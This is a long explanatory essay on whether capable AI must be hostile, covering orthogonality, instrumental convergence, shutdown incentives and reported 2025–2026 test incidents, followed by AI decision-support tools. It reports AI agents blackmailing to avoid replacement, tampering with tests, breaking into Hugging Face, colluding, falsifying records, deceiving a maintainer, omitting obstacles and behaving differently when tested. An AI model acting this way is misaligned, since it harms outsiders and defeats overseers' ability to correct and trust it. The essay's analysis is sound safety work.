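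Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program far better than today's best. An ordinary Go program is no threat, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, the imaginary program must realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But if it can think about such things, it should also be able to see that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that its thinking would stop just short of that.

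The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could think about whether its goal was a good one, but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard would be its current goal. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep its current goal.

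There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker obeys, it will get a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. It changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

He also explains why the Go program might consider a moral statement and reject it. A more intelligent being is less likely to believe false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the statement "killing everyone is bad" is also false if killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins. Müller and Cannon would answer that "bad" doesn't mean that. But the program could agree with them about what the word means and still care only about Go.

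Häggström's reply works if the machine has a fixed final goal that governs everything it does. Müller and Cannon compare general intelligence to an army general who realises that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. This example supports Häggström, since the general gives up one goal for another that she already has. But people also seem to change their deepest aims, and Häggström acknowledges that it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. If AI systems' goals turn out to be as unsettled as people's, his reply applies less to them. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if someone designed or used it badly.

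### Must a superintelligence be moral?

Häggström's reply could fail if moral truth would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind. He notes that this would require that objective moral truths exist, that an intelligent being could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers disagree about each condition. Häggström considers it unlikely that all three hold but can't rule it out.

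In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes understanding what is right from being motivated to do it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and give people good moral advice, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, understanding ethics gives it no motive to stop making them.

Dung argues that even if moral internalism is true, a superintelligence that knew the moral truth might not want to act well. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must feel some motivation to do it. On Dung's reading, this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists usually accept that a professor could know everything about ethics and not care about it at all. They just deny that the professor really makes moral judgements when he says that stealing is wrong. They would say the same of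 a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone.

Dung also cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

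Dung describes a less direct connection, suggested by the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton's hypothesis is that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, training a system to be generally intelligent might usually give it some moral sensitivity. Dung replies that being sensitive to moral facts isn't the same as caring about them. This distinction is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, but in practice training might still usually produce both.

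Dung thinks current methods give some reason to believe that an AI system can become very capable without having goals that people want. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward function, the rule for scoring what the system does. The same methods work for a very wide range of reward functions, including silly ones. Some video-game systems became very skilled at going round in circles forever, which nobody wanted, because this earned more points than playing the game properly.

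This evidence has limits, some of which Dung points out himself. We don't know whether every reward function could produce the broad ability of a superintelligence, or only some. We also can't tell from a score exactly which goal a system has learned. A dog that gets food for coming when its owner whistles may come for the food or for the company, and its owner can't tell which until the dog has to choose between them.

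Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a moral machine might replace us with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

### How conflict can arise without hostility

A machine can come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which also set out the orthogonality thesis. The claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that the same means are useful for many different final goals. Häggström's list of these means includes self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and keeping one's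 final goal unchanged.

Another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, summed up why a machine might protect itself: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct. This is the main reply to Zador and LeCun. Natural selection could produce a machine that tries to survive, but so could almost any goal that requires the machine to keep working.

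Competition for resources can set people and machines against each other even if neither wishes the other harm. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people will compete for it.

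A small example makes the claim about self-preservation more precise. Suppose a system can either shut down or keep running, and if it keeps running, it can choose freely among three outcomes. We know nothing about what the system values, so we give shutdown and each of the three outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each of the four then has a one in four chance of being the most valuable, so the system does better by staying on three times in four. With n outcomes in place of three, the chance that staying on is better is n/(n + 1), which is about 99% when n is 100.

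The system in the example assigns shutdown a value in the same way as any other outcome, and the example doesn't assume that it fears shutdown. Staying on is usually the better choice because it leaves more outcomes to choose from. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for a standard class of decision problems.

Having more possible futures gives a system a reason to stay on only if it can influence which one happens. If chance picked A, B or C with equal probability, staying on would be worth the average of their values. That average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so the system would prefer staying on in only half of cases.

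### Trained systems are not random draws

The three-in-four result assumes that an AI system's values are drawn at random, but developers don't choose its goals that way, and they can train it to accept shutdown. Suppose training gives shutdown a fixed value s, while A, B and C keep their random values. Staying on is then best with probability 1 − s³. If s is 0.5, the probability is about 88%. If s is 0.9, it falls to about 27%, so the system will usually accept shutdown.

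But by the same formula, greater capability could matter even if a system's goals stayed the same, because a more capable system can bring about more outcomes. With 20 outcomes instead of three, the probability is 1 − s²⁰, which is about 88% when s is 0.9. To return it to 27%, training would have to raise s to about 0.984. Safety training that is sufficient for one system might therefore be insufficient for a more capable one. This calculation assumes that each new outcome has its own independent value. If most of them were nearly the same to the system, like painting a wall on Monday or on Tuesday, they would raise the probability much less.

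In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's conclusions by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would have reason to do. He found that such an agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. An option that is best three times in four is not one that every agent has reason to choose. Being best also shows only what the agent would prefer if no option required it to give anything up.

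Staying on against people's wishes usually has drawbacks for the system. Suppose it has to overcome resistance or loses people's co-operation, and this reduces the value of A, B and C by 0.2 each. The chance that staying on is best then falls from 75% to about 55%. Human societies rely on such deterrents. As Grace points out, even very bad people mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interests. She also notes that incentives probably work less well on more capable beings, who may lose little by getting their way.

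Boudry considers instrumental convergence as a whole weak and speculative, and thinks a desire for self-preservation must come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The claim about self-preservation is too strong, because the coffee robot needs only a goal that shutdown would frustrate, the knowledge that shutdown is possible, and a tendency to choose whatever serves the goal best. It is more useful to ask whether real systems have that tendency.

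### Must an AI pursue its goals single-mindedly?

Grace doubts that AI systems must pursue their goals as relentlessly as the argument assumes. The danger is clearest for a system that always chooses whatever would best achieve its goal. No physical system can fully do this because it would take too much computation, so real systems only approximate it. Grace describes systems that go to different lengths to control a room's temperature. A simple thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a better one might also open the windows. A machine that pursued a temperature of 68 degrees Fahrenheit relentlessly enough might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire.

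Many useful systems could stay near the thermostat's end of this range. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as walking north when it is in the hallway. Together the rules produce a tidy house, but the robot never searches for new ways to keep the house tidy, so it would not discover that it could prevent mess by locking its owners out. It has a goal in the loose sense that its actions steer towards an outcome, but it doesn't take every opportunity to bring that outcome about.

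Developers have some reason to prefer AI systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. Employers often favour staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's success by unforeseen means. If a single-minded system causes expensive side effects, customers will want one that is less so. Grace expects these incentives to be weaker than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

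Some researchers think an AI system would gradually make itself more consistent, since inconsistent preferences waste opportunities. Grace replies that a system may not know how to fix its preferences. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. To fix the inconsistency, it lowers the value it places on oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences are still circular, so it is no more consistent than before.

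In 2022, Grace thought demand might mostly be for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. Developers have since put great effort into agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. This makes AI less likely to consist mainly of passive tools, but it doesn't show that agents will maximise anything. A system can be good at long tasks and still give up, follow rules or stop when told to.

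How far ahead a goal reaches also matters. Someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to save for a better coach. An AI system whose goal ends with today's task would similarly gain little from a long plan to collect money or power. Grace notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for machines that do. But shorter goals can still cause trouble, because an agent that must finish a project by the end of the year has some reason to avoid shutdown until then.

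### How close do an AI's values need to be to ours?

People's values differ, and one person's values might change after careful thought. Grace argues that there is therefore a region of acceptable values, and that a future controlled by an AI system with values in that region might be no worse for you than one controlled by other people. The risk then depends on how wide the region is and how close to it training can bring an AI system's values.

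Grace is fairly optimistic about training. An older argument held that human values are fragile because the future could be terrible if a machine's values left out just one thing, such as the dislike of boredom. The machine might then repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace compares this to a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI system that has learned from many photographs almost never does. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom, but a system that learned from many examples might not.

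One weakness of the comparison is that a program that generates typical faces only has to resemble its examples, while an agent with a goal searches for the option that scores highest. Suppose an agent compares a thousand equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest estimate will appear about 3.2 points better than average, though it is no better than the rest. If the agent compared only ten plans, the top one would appear about 1.5 points better. The more plans a system compares, the more its choice depends on mistakes in what it has learned to value. Small mistakes may therefore matter more in a very capable system, unless it checks unusual plans with people or keeps to familiar ones.

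Grace also describes a case in which a system understands that it is in training and pretends to have the goals its developers want, so that they release it. Its real goals could then be almost anything. She thinks an AI's values could be very close to ours if developers avoid creating such systems. But good behaviour during training doesn't show that they have succeeded, because a system that was pretending would also behave well.

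### What remains for evidence to settle

Greater capability does not guarantee that an AI will be hostile or kind to people, and an AI that isn't hostile may still be unsafe. The danger depends on facts about trained systems that can't be deduced from a definition of intelligence. One is whether they pursue lasting goals across many situations or mostly follow patterns that apply to the task in front of them. Another is whether they stay willing to accept correction as they gain more ways to avoid it. Tests and incidents involving current systems provide some evidence about both, but a system that behaves well when it has few options may behave differently when it has many.

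## How do present AI systems behave when their task conflicts with what people want?

Present AI systems mostly stay within the limits people set, but some overstep them when they can't finish a task otherwise. In 2026, agents under test attacked real organisations for this reason. The way developers train these systems probably explains much of this behaviour.

### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if the developer wanted something else. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Out of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, the model writes a correct program in two and passes by tampering with the tests in ten. All 12 attempts earn the same score, so five sixths of the reward goes to tampering, and the model becomes more likely to tamper next time. If the problem has no correct solution,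 tampering earns all the reward.

Developers can penalise cheating only when they detect it. If they catch nine out of ten cases of tampering, the tenth still earns a reward, and it is probably one of the best hidden. So if developers detect fewer cases over time, the model may have learned to tamper less, or to tamper in ways they miss.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a test for this kind of cheating. An agent had to break into a program and bring back a secret string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI chose the hardest problems from the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym and hid a second flag in the testing system, which the agent had no permission to attack. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, made a serious attempt to get the hidden flag in 55.4% of runs.

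OpenAI says models misbehave in coding mostly because they are overeager and read instructions loosely, assuming they may do anything that isn't clearly forbidden.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios set at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic reported, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major developer it tested showed some willingness to do this kind of harm. It attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning and said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

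Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The results show that these models could plan and carry out blackmail in a situation like this, but not how often such situations arise.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, criticised this kind of research by comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, had no strong theory to test, and were too quick to see human abilities in the animals. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, later concluded from video recordings that his chimpanzee Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers. Similarly, a model that writes a blackmail note may be continuing a story in which blackmail seems the likely next step.

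This is a good reason not to infer a lasting motive from the 2025 experiments. It is less persuasive for the 2026 incidents, in which agents acted on real systems and nobody had written a story that called for what they did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an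 unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target program. ExploitGym estimates that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a general way to get a passing score. They soon worked out the correct flags, but believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

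Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it seemed useful to the group's effort to cheat. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. When they wrote down a reason, it was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

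Instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals, fits some of this behaviour. The agents sought access and information because these seemed likely to help them pass. But they did not consistently try to preserve themselves. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that other agents could learn from the results. Several of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together in certain cases, which may have encouraged them to help each other.

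The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, although it was one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

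Based on its own tests after the incident, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented it. One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Both could be right, because a safeguard can block an agent without changing what the agent tries to do.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

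AISI found a similar problem in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

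Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

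AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name recalls folk tales in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from the large developers defied what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. The attack on Hugging Face and AISI's incident were therefore not isolated, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly.

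### Did newer models behave better?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the two models. The first four results come from the system card's own tests, the fifth from a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and the last from AISI.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
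|---|---|---|
| Attacked the testing system to get the hidden flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag when repeating OpenAI staff's coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack on outsiders in a simulated cyber exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

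The hidden-flag result is encouraging because OpenAI created the test after the Hugging Face attack and did not build training exercises to match it. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks, and Astra seems to have applied that lesson in a new situation. A rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that a model never cheats. A model that cheats once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without cheating.

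For the coding comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past work and had both models redo the last step with simulated tools. An automatic monitor looked for serious actions, meaning those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 by Astra and 73 by Sol. If the two models were equally likely to receive a flag, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications and, without asking, it used another service's credentials to read messages. Astra's rate is low, at about one flag per 1,600 tasks, but a million tasks would still produce about 630 flags.

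AISI's simulated exercise gave the opposite result. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed an attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, far more often than Sol, while the older GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of runs. The exercise was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In figures OpenAI published, clearer instructions greatly reduced this behavior in Astra, from 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet to 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

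This fits the explanation that models treat anything not forbidden as allowed, but Astra had often considered the limits. In a group of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce the behaviour, its written reasoning always discussed what the task allowed. It also often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This shows that a developer can act on a bad test result before releasing a model to the public.

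Later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated High for AI self-improvement. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is a serious fault in an assistant, because people can't decide what to do about an obstacle they don't know about. Zvi, the blogger behind thezvi, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading. We can't tell from the scores alone whether he is right.

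### Can AI help to fix these failures?

Anthropic published more hopeful evidence in August 2026. In its study, AI systems that do research mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. If this works more widely, greater capability could help with alignment as well as make misbehaviour more dangerous, and efforts to correct AI systems might keep pace with their growing capability.

Researchers can only target failures that someone has noticed, and mitigation may not eliminate them. People also need to trust the AI systems that do this work. AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Apollo found 17 cases of falsified data in 10,000 runs of a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. It found none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. However, when asked follow-up questions,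 Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

### When a model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects people to check its actions. In one version of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

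Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions can't hurt anyone. Astra often considered whether AISI's cyber exercise was a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is therefore still dangerous, because it could mistake a real target for a fake one.

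A short calculation shows how much recognition can distort a result. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and r₂ its rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

m = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so r₁ is zero and r₂ = m/(1 − a). If it recognises half of the tests, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% means it misbehaves in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the same measured rate means it misbehaves in 20% of those it doesn't recognise.

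Apollo found mentions of being tested in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short time available for testing. In the comparison of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

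OpenAI's check is useful, but it detects only the suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI has since reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. Financial Express reports that when researchers told Astra to change how it reasoned, it complied in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When a model's written reasoning reveals less, the absence of any mention of a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

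### Capability and hostility

This evidence suggests that greater capability doesn't by itself make AI systems hostile. Astra is more capable than Sol, yet it misbehaved less in most of the tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and AISI's agents were trying to solve an exercise. The highest severity level in OpenAI's monitoring is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model was flagged at that level in the 54,218 coding tasks. However, a model might still want power but have had no chance to act on that wish, or have learned to hide it.

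An AI system can be unsafe without being hostile. The maintainer in AISI's incident was the target of a campaign of deception, and accepting the malicious code would have been just as harmful whether or not the agent wished him harm. More capable systems can also do more damage with each such action. If a new model oversteps half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the total damage is five times as great.

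Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The results so far support this. Training made Astra much less likely to cheat in the hidden-flag test, but AISI still found a situation in which Astra overstepped more often than its predecessor. Developers therefore have to test each new model separately for alignment, and those tests become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them.

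## Why work on AI that helps people decide?

The idea that machines could help people think is about as old as the worry that machines might overtake them. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described recording how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85% of his thinking time went on getting ready to think. In one case he spent hours converting figures from different experiments into a comparable form, then saw what they meant within seconds. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals and judged the results. If the preparation had been instant, he would have finished his thinking nearly seven times as fast, though the exact figure means little because he studied only himself. Licklider also conceded that machines might one day do most thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership could last 10 years or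 500.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that human problems were growing more complex and urgent faster than people's ability to deal with them. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as a single system, so a better tool could change how someone thought as well as how fast they worked. To show the effect of a worse tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. If all pencils had been that heavy, he suggested, people would have written less and developed different ways of thinking. He proposed to start by helping the people who designed such tools, so that each improvement would speed up the next, as in Good's loop but with people still part of the process.

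### The case for acting now

Engelbart's worry is more serious now because AI may itself cause many of the urgent problems. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) write about existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They argue that fast AI progress will give people more high-stakes decisions to make and less time to make them, and that AI can improve those decisions. They also argue that people can influence which AI applications arrive first, and that getting helpful ones even a few months sooner can matter.

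The claim about time doesn't require a full intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. They expect this even if AI doesn't improve itself and developers stop adding compute. At that pace, an 18-month treaty negotiation would span 15 years' worth of change, so the treaty might regulate machines that nobody used any more by the time the parties signed it. To keep the treaty as current as it would be today, they would have to finish in about eight weeks. A government that now faces two grave decisions a year would face 20, which would leave about 18 days for each instead of six months.

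These figures hold only if everything speeds up equally. Some work would still have to wait for events in the outside world, so a health ministry might have longer to decide than an agency that deals with cyberattacks. But institutions that are slow today would fall behind wherever change was fast.

People can fail to notice a problem, fail to agree on a response, or agree on one and fail to carry it out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think AI could help with each of these. For example, a forecasting system might warn of a danger earlier, and an automated negotiator might find a deal that two rival countries would accept. Better information and more thorough analysis plausibly improve decisions, but only experiments can show whether people decide better with AI help.

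Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring a useful tool forward by decades, because companies would build it long before then. They think the gain might be only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for tools that are hard to imagine or sell.

Another reason not to leave the order to chance is that AI is still better at coding than at tasks that need judgement. Without deliberate effort, it may increase people's power to build things before it improves their judgement about whether to build them.

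A few months can matter because a protective tool may arrive just before or just after the danger it protects against. Suppose a system for detecting engineered viruses will arrive between 12 months before and 12 months after AI that helps people design them, with every gap equally likely. The detection system has a 50% chance of coming first, and the average period without protection is three months. Bringing the system forward by three months raises that chance to 62.5% and cuts the average unprotected period to about 1.7 months. But if the gap could be as long as ten years in either direction, the same three months would raise the chance only to about 51%. A few months therefore matter most when the danger and the protection depend on similar advances in AI, since they will then tend to arrive close together.

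The head of Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for reviewing research, guesses that the critical period between AI speeding up its own development and the arrival of superintelligence will last perhaps six to 12 months. His estimate appears in Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, which is based on a talk from October 2025. If it is roughly right, an institution that starts looking for an AI adviser when the period begins may not have time to test one before it ends.

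### What the tools would do

Some tools would help people find out what is true. Elicit's head imagines a reliability score next to each person's name on social media, based on, say, 300 of their claims that an AI system has found and checked. If 240 of them were true, the score would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 20 claims, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to separate a careful writer from a careless one. The score also depends on which claims the system chooses. A politician could make hundreds of accurate remarks about the weather, lie about one vote, and still score well, so the system would need to weigh claims by importance, which is a matter of judgement.

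Forethought, the research group that also published Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper, describes in *Design sketches* (2026) a forecasting system that people could use like a search engine. A minister might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn this into questions with definite answers, such as whether a British model will rank among the world's top ten. It would look up how often similar things have happened, search for newer evidence and give a probability for each question. Finally, it would explain how its questions differ from what the minister had in mind.

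Developers can train such a system because they can eventually check its forecasts against what happened. A common method scores a forecast of probability p as (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident forecast of 90% scores 0.25. The system therefore does best by giving the true probability. This works less well for the questions that matter most here. A forecast about whether a treaty will last ten years takes ten years to score, and if nothing like the event has happened before, there is no past frequency to start from. Forethought considers present systems comparable to strong human forecasters, but acknowledges that the systems often fail to detect when a question lies outside their experience.

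A related design explores possible outcomes of a decision rather than predicting one. The user describes the decision, and AI systems play the people affected by it in hundreds of simulated futures, with another system as referee. This could reveal possibilities that a committee had missed. The percentage of runs that end in a given outcome deserves less trust, because a referee that underestimates public anger will do so in every run, and adding more runs won't correct the error.

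People also make decisions they later regret, even when they have the facts. *Design sketches for angels on the shoulder* describes a "guardian angel" that would warn people when they were about to make such a decision and help them think through what they really wanted. If someone started writing a letter of resignation at midnight after an argument, it might ask whether they would still want to send it in the morning. It would have to distinguish rash decisions from brave ones, because warning against every unusual choice would make people timid. The person's past behaviour may not be enough to tell them apart.

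Negotiation is difficult partly because there are so many possible agreements. If two countries have to settle ten issues with three options each, there are 59,049 possible agreements. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a neutral AI system to which each side could confidentially reveal its priorities. The system could examine every possible agreement and propose one only if both sides preferred it to no agreement. Confidentiality would remove one reason to lie, since the other side would never see the answers. But each country could still get a better deal by exaggerating how much it disliked a concession, so the system would not always find the best agreement.

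An agreement also has to work between parties that don't trust each other. Two countries might both want to limit the size of AI training runs but refuse to let foreign inspectors examine their data centres. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest an AI inspector that could read the sensitive records and report only whether anyone had broken the limit. It could then delete everything else it had learned, which a human inspector can't do. Each country would first need to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with it.

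### How to bring them forward

A lack of data is often the main obstacle, because few people keep good records of judgement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of mistakes in decision-making, which developers could use to train a system to spot new ones. Better tests would help too, since developers work hard to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Elicit's head would like one test of whether ChatGPT is biased in favour of OpenAI, and another of whether things a model calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Publishing the results would give companies with bad scores a commercial reason to improve.

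Specialised software can get more out of an existing model, for example by having it list the evidence against a plan before it recommends anything. The next model may make such software unnecessary, but building it could still be worthwhile if it gave people a better tool during a critical year.

Compute will matter more as AI does more of the research. In the earlier example, the hardware from one training run could supply the equivalent of 8,700 workers. A company that assigned 5% of them to forecasting would have 435 working on it the next day, without hiring anyone. Persuading a few executives or officials to do this could therefore achieve more than years of work by a small team. The tools would also then depend on the priorities of those few people.

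These tools only help if people use them. Forethought expects the first users to be mostly governments, companies and other organisations, where a particular person has to risk their reputation on a new tool and so needs evidence that it works. A system that forecasts events a year ahead needs at least a year to build a track record, however quickly its developers can improve it. This delay seems the best reason to start before the tools are very good.

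Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that more than half might do so later. They don't derive these shares from a calculation. The argument supports moving some people into the field, but how many depends on what they would otherwise be doing.

### Advisers that might counsel against a race

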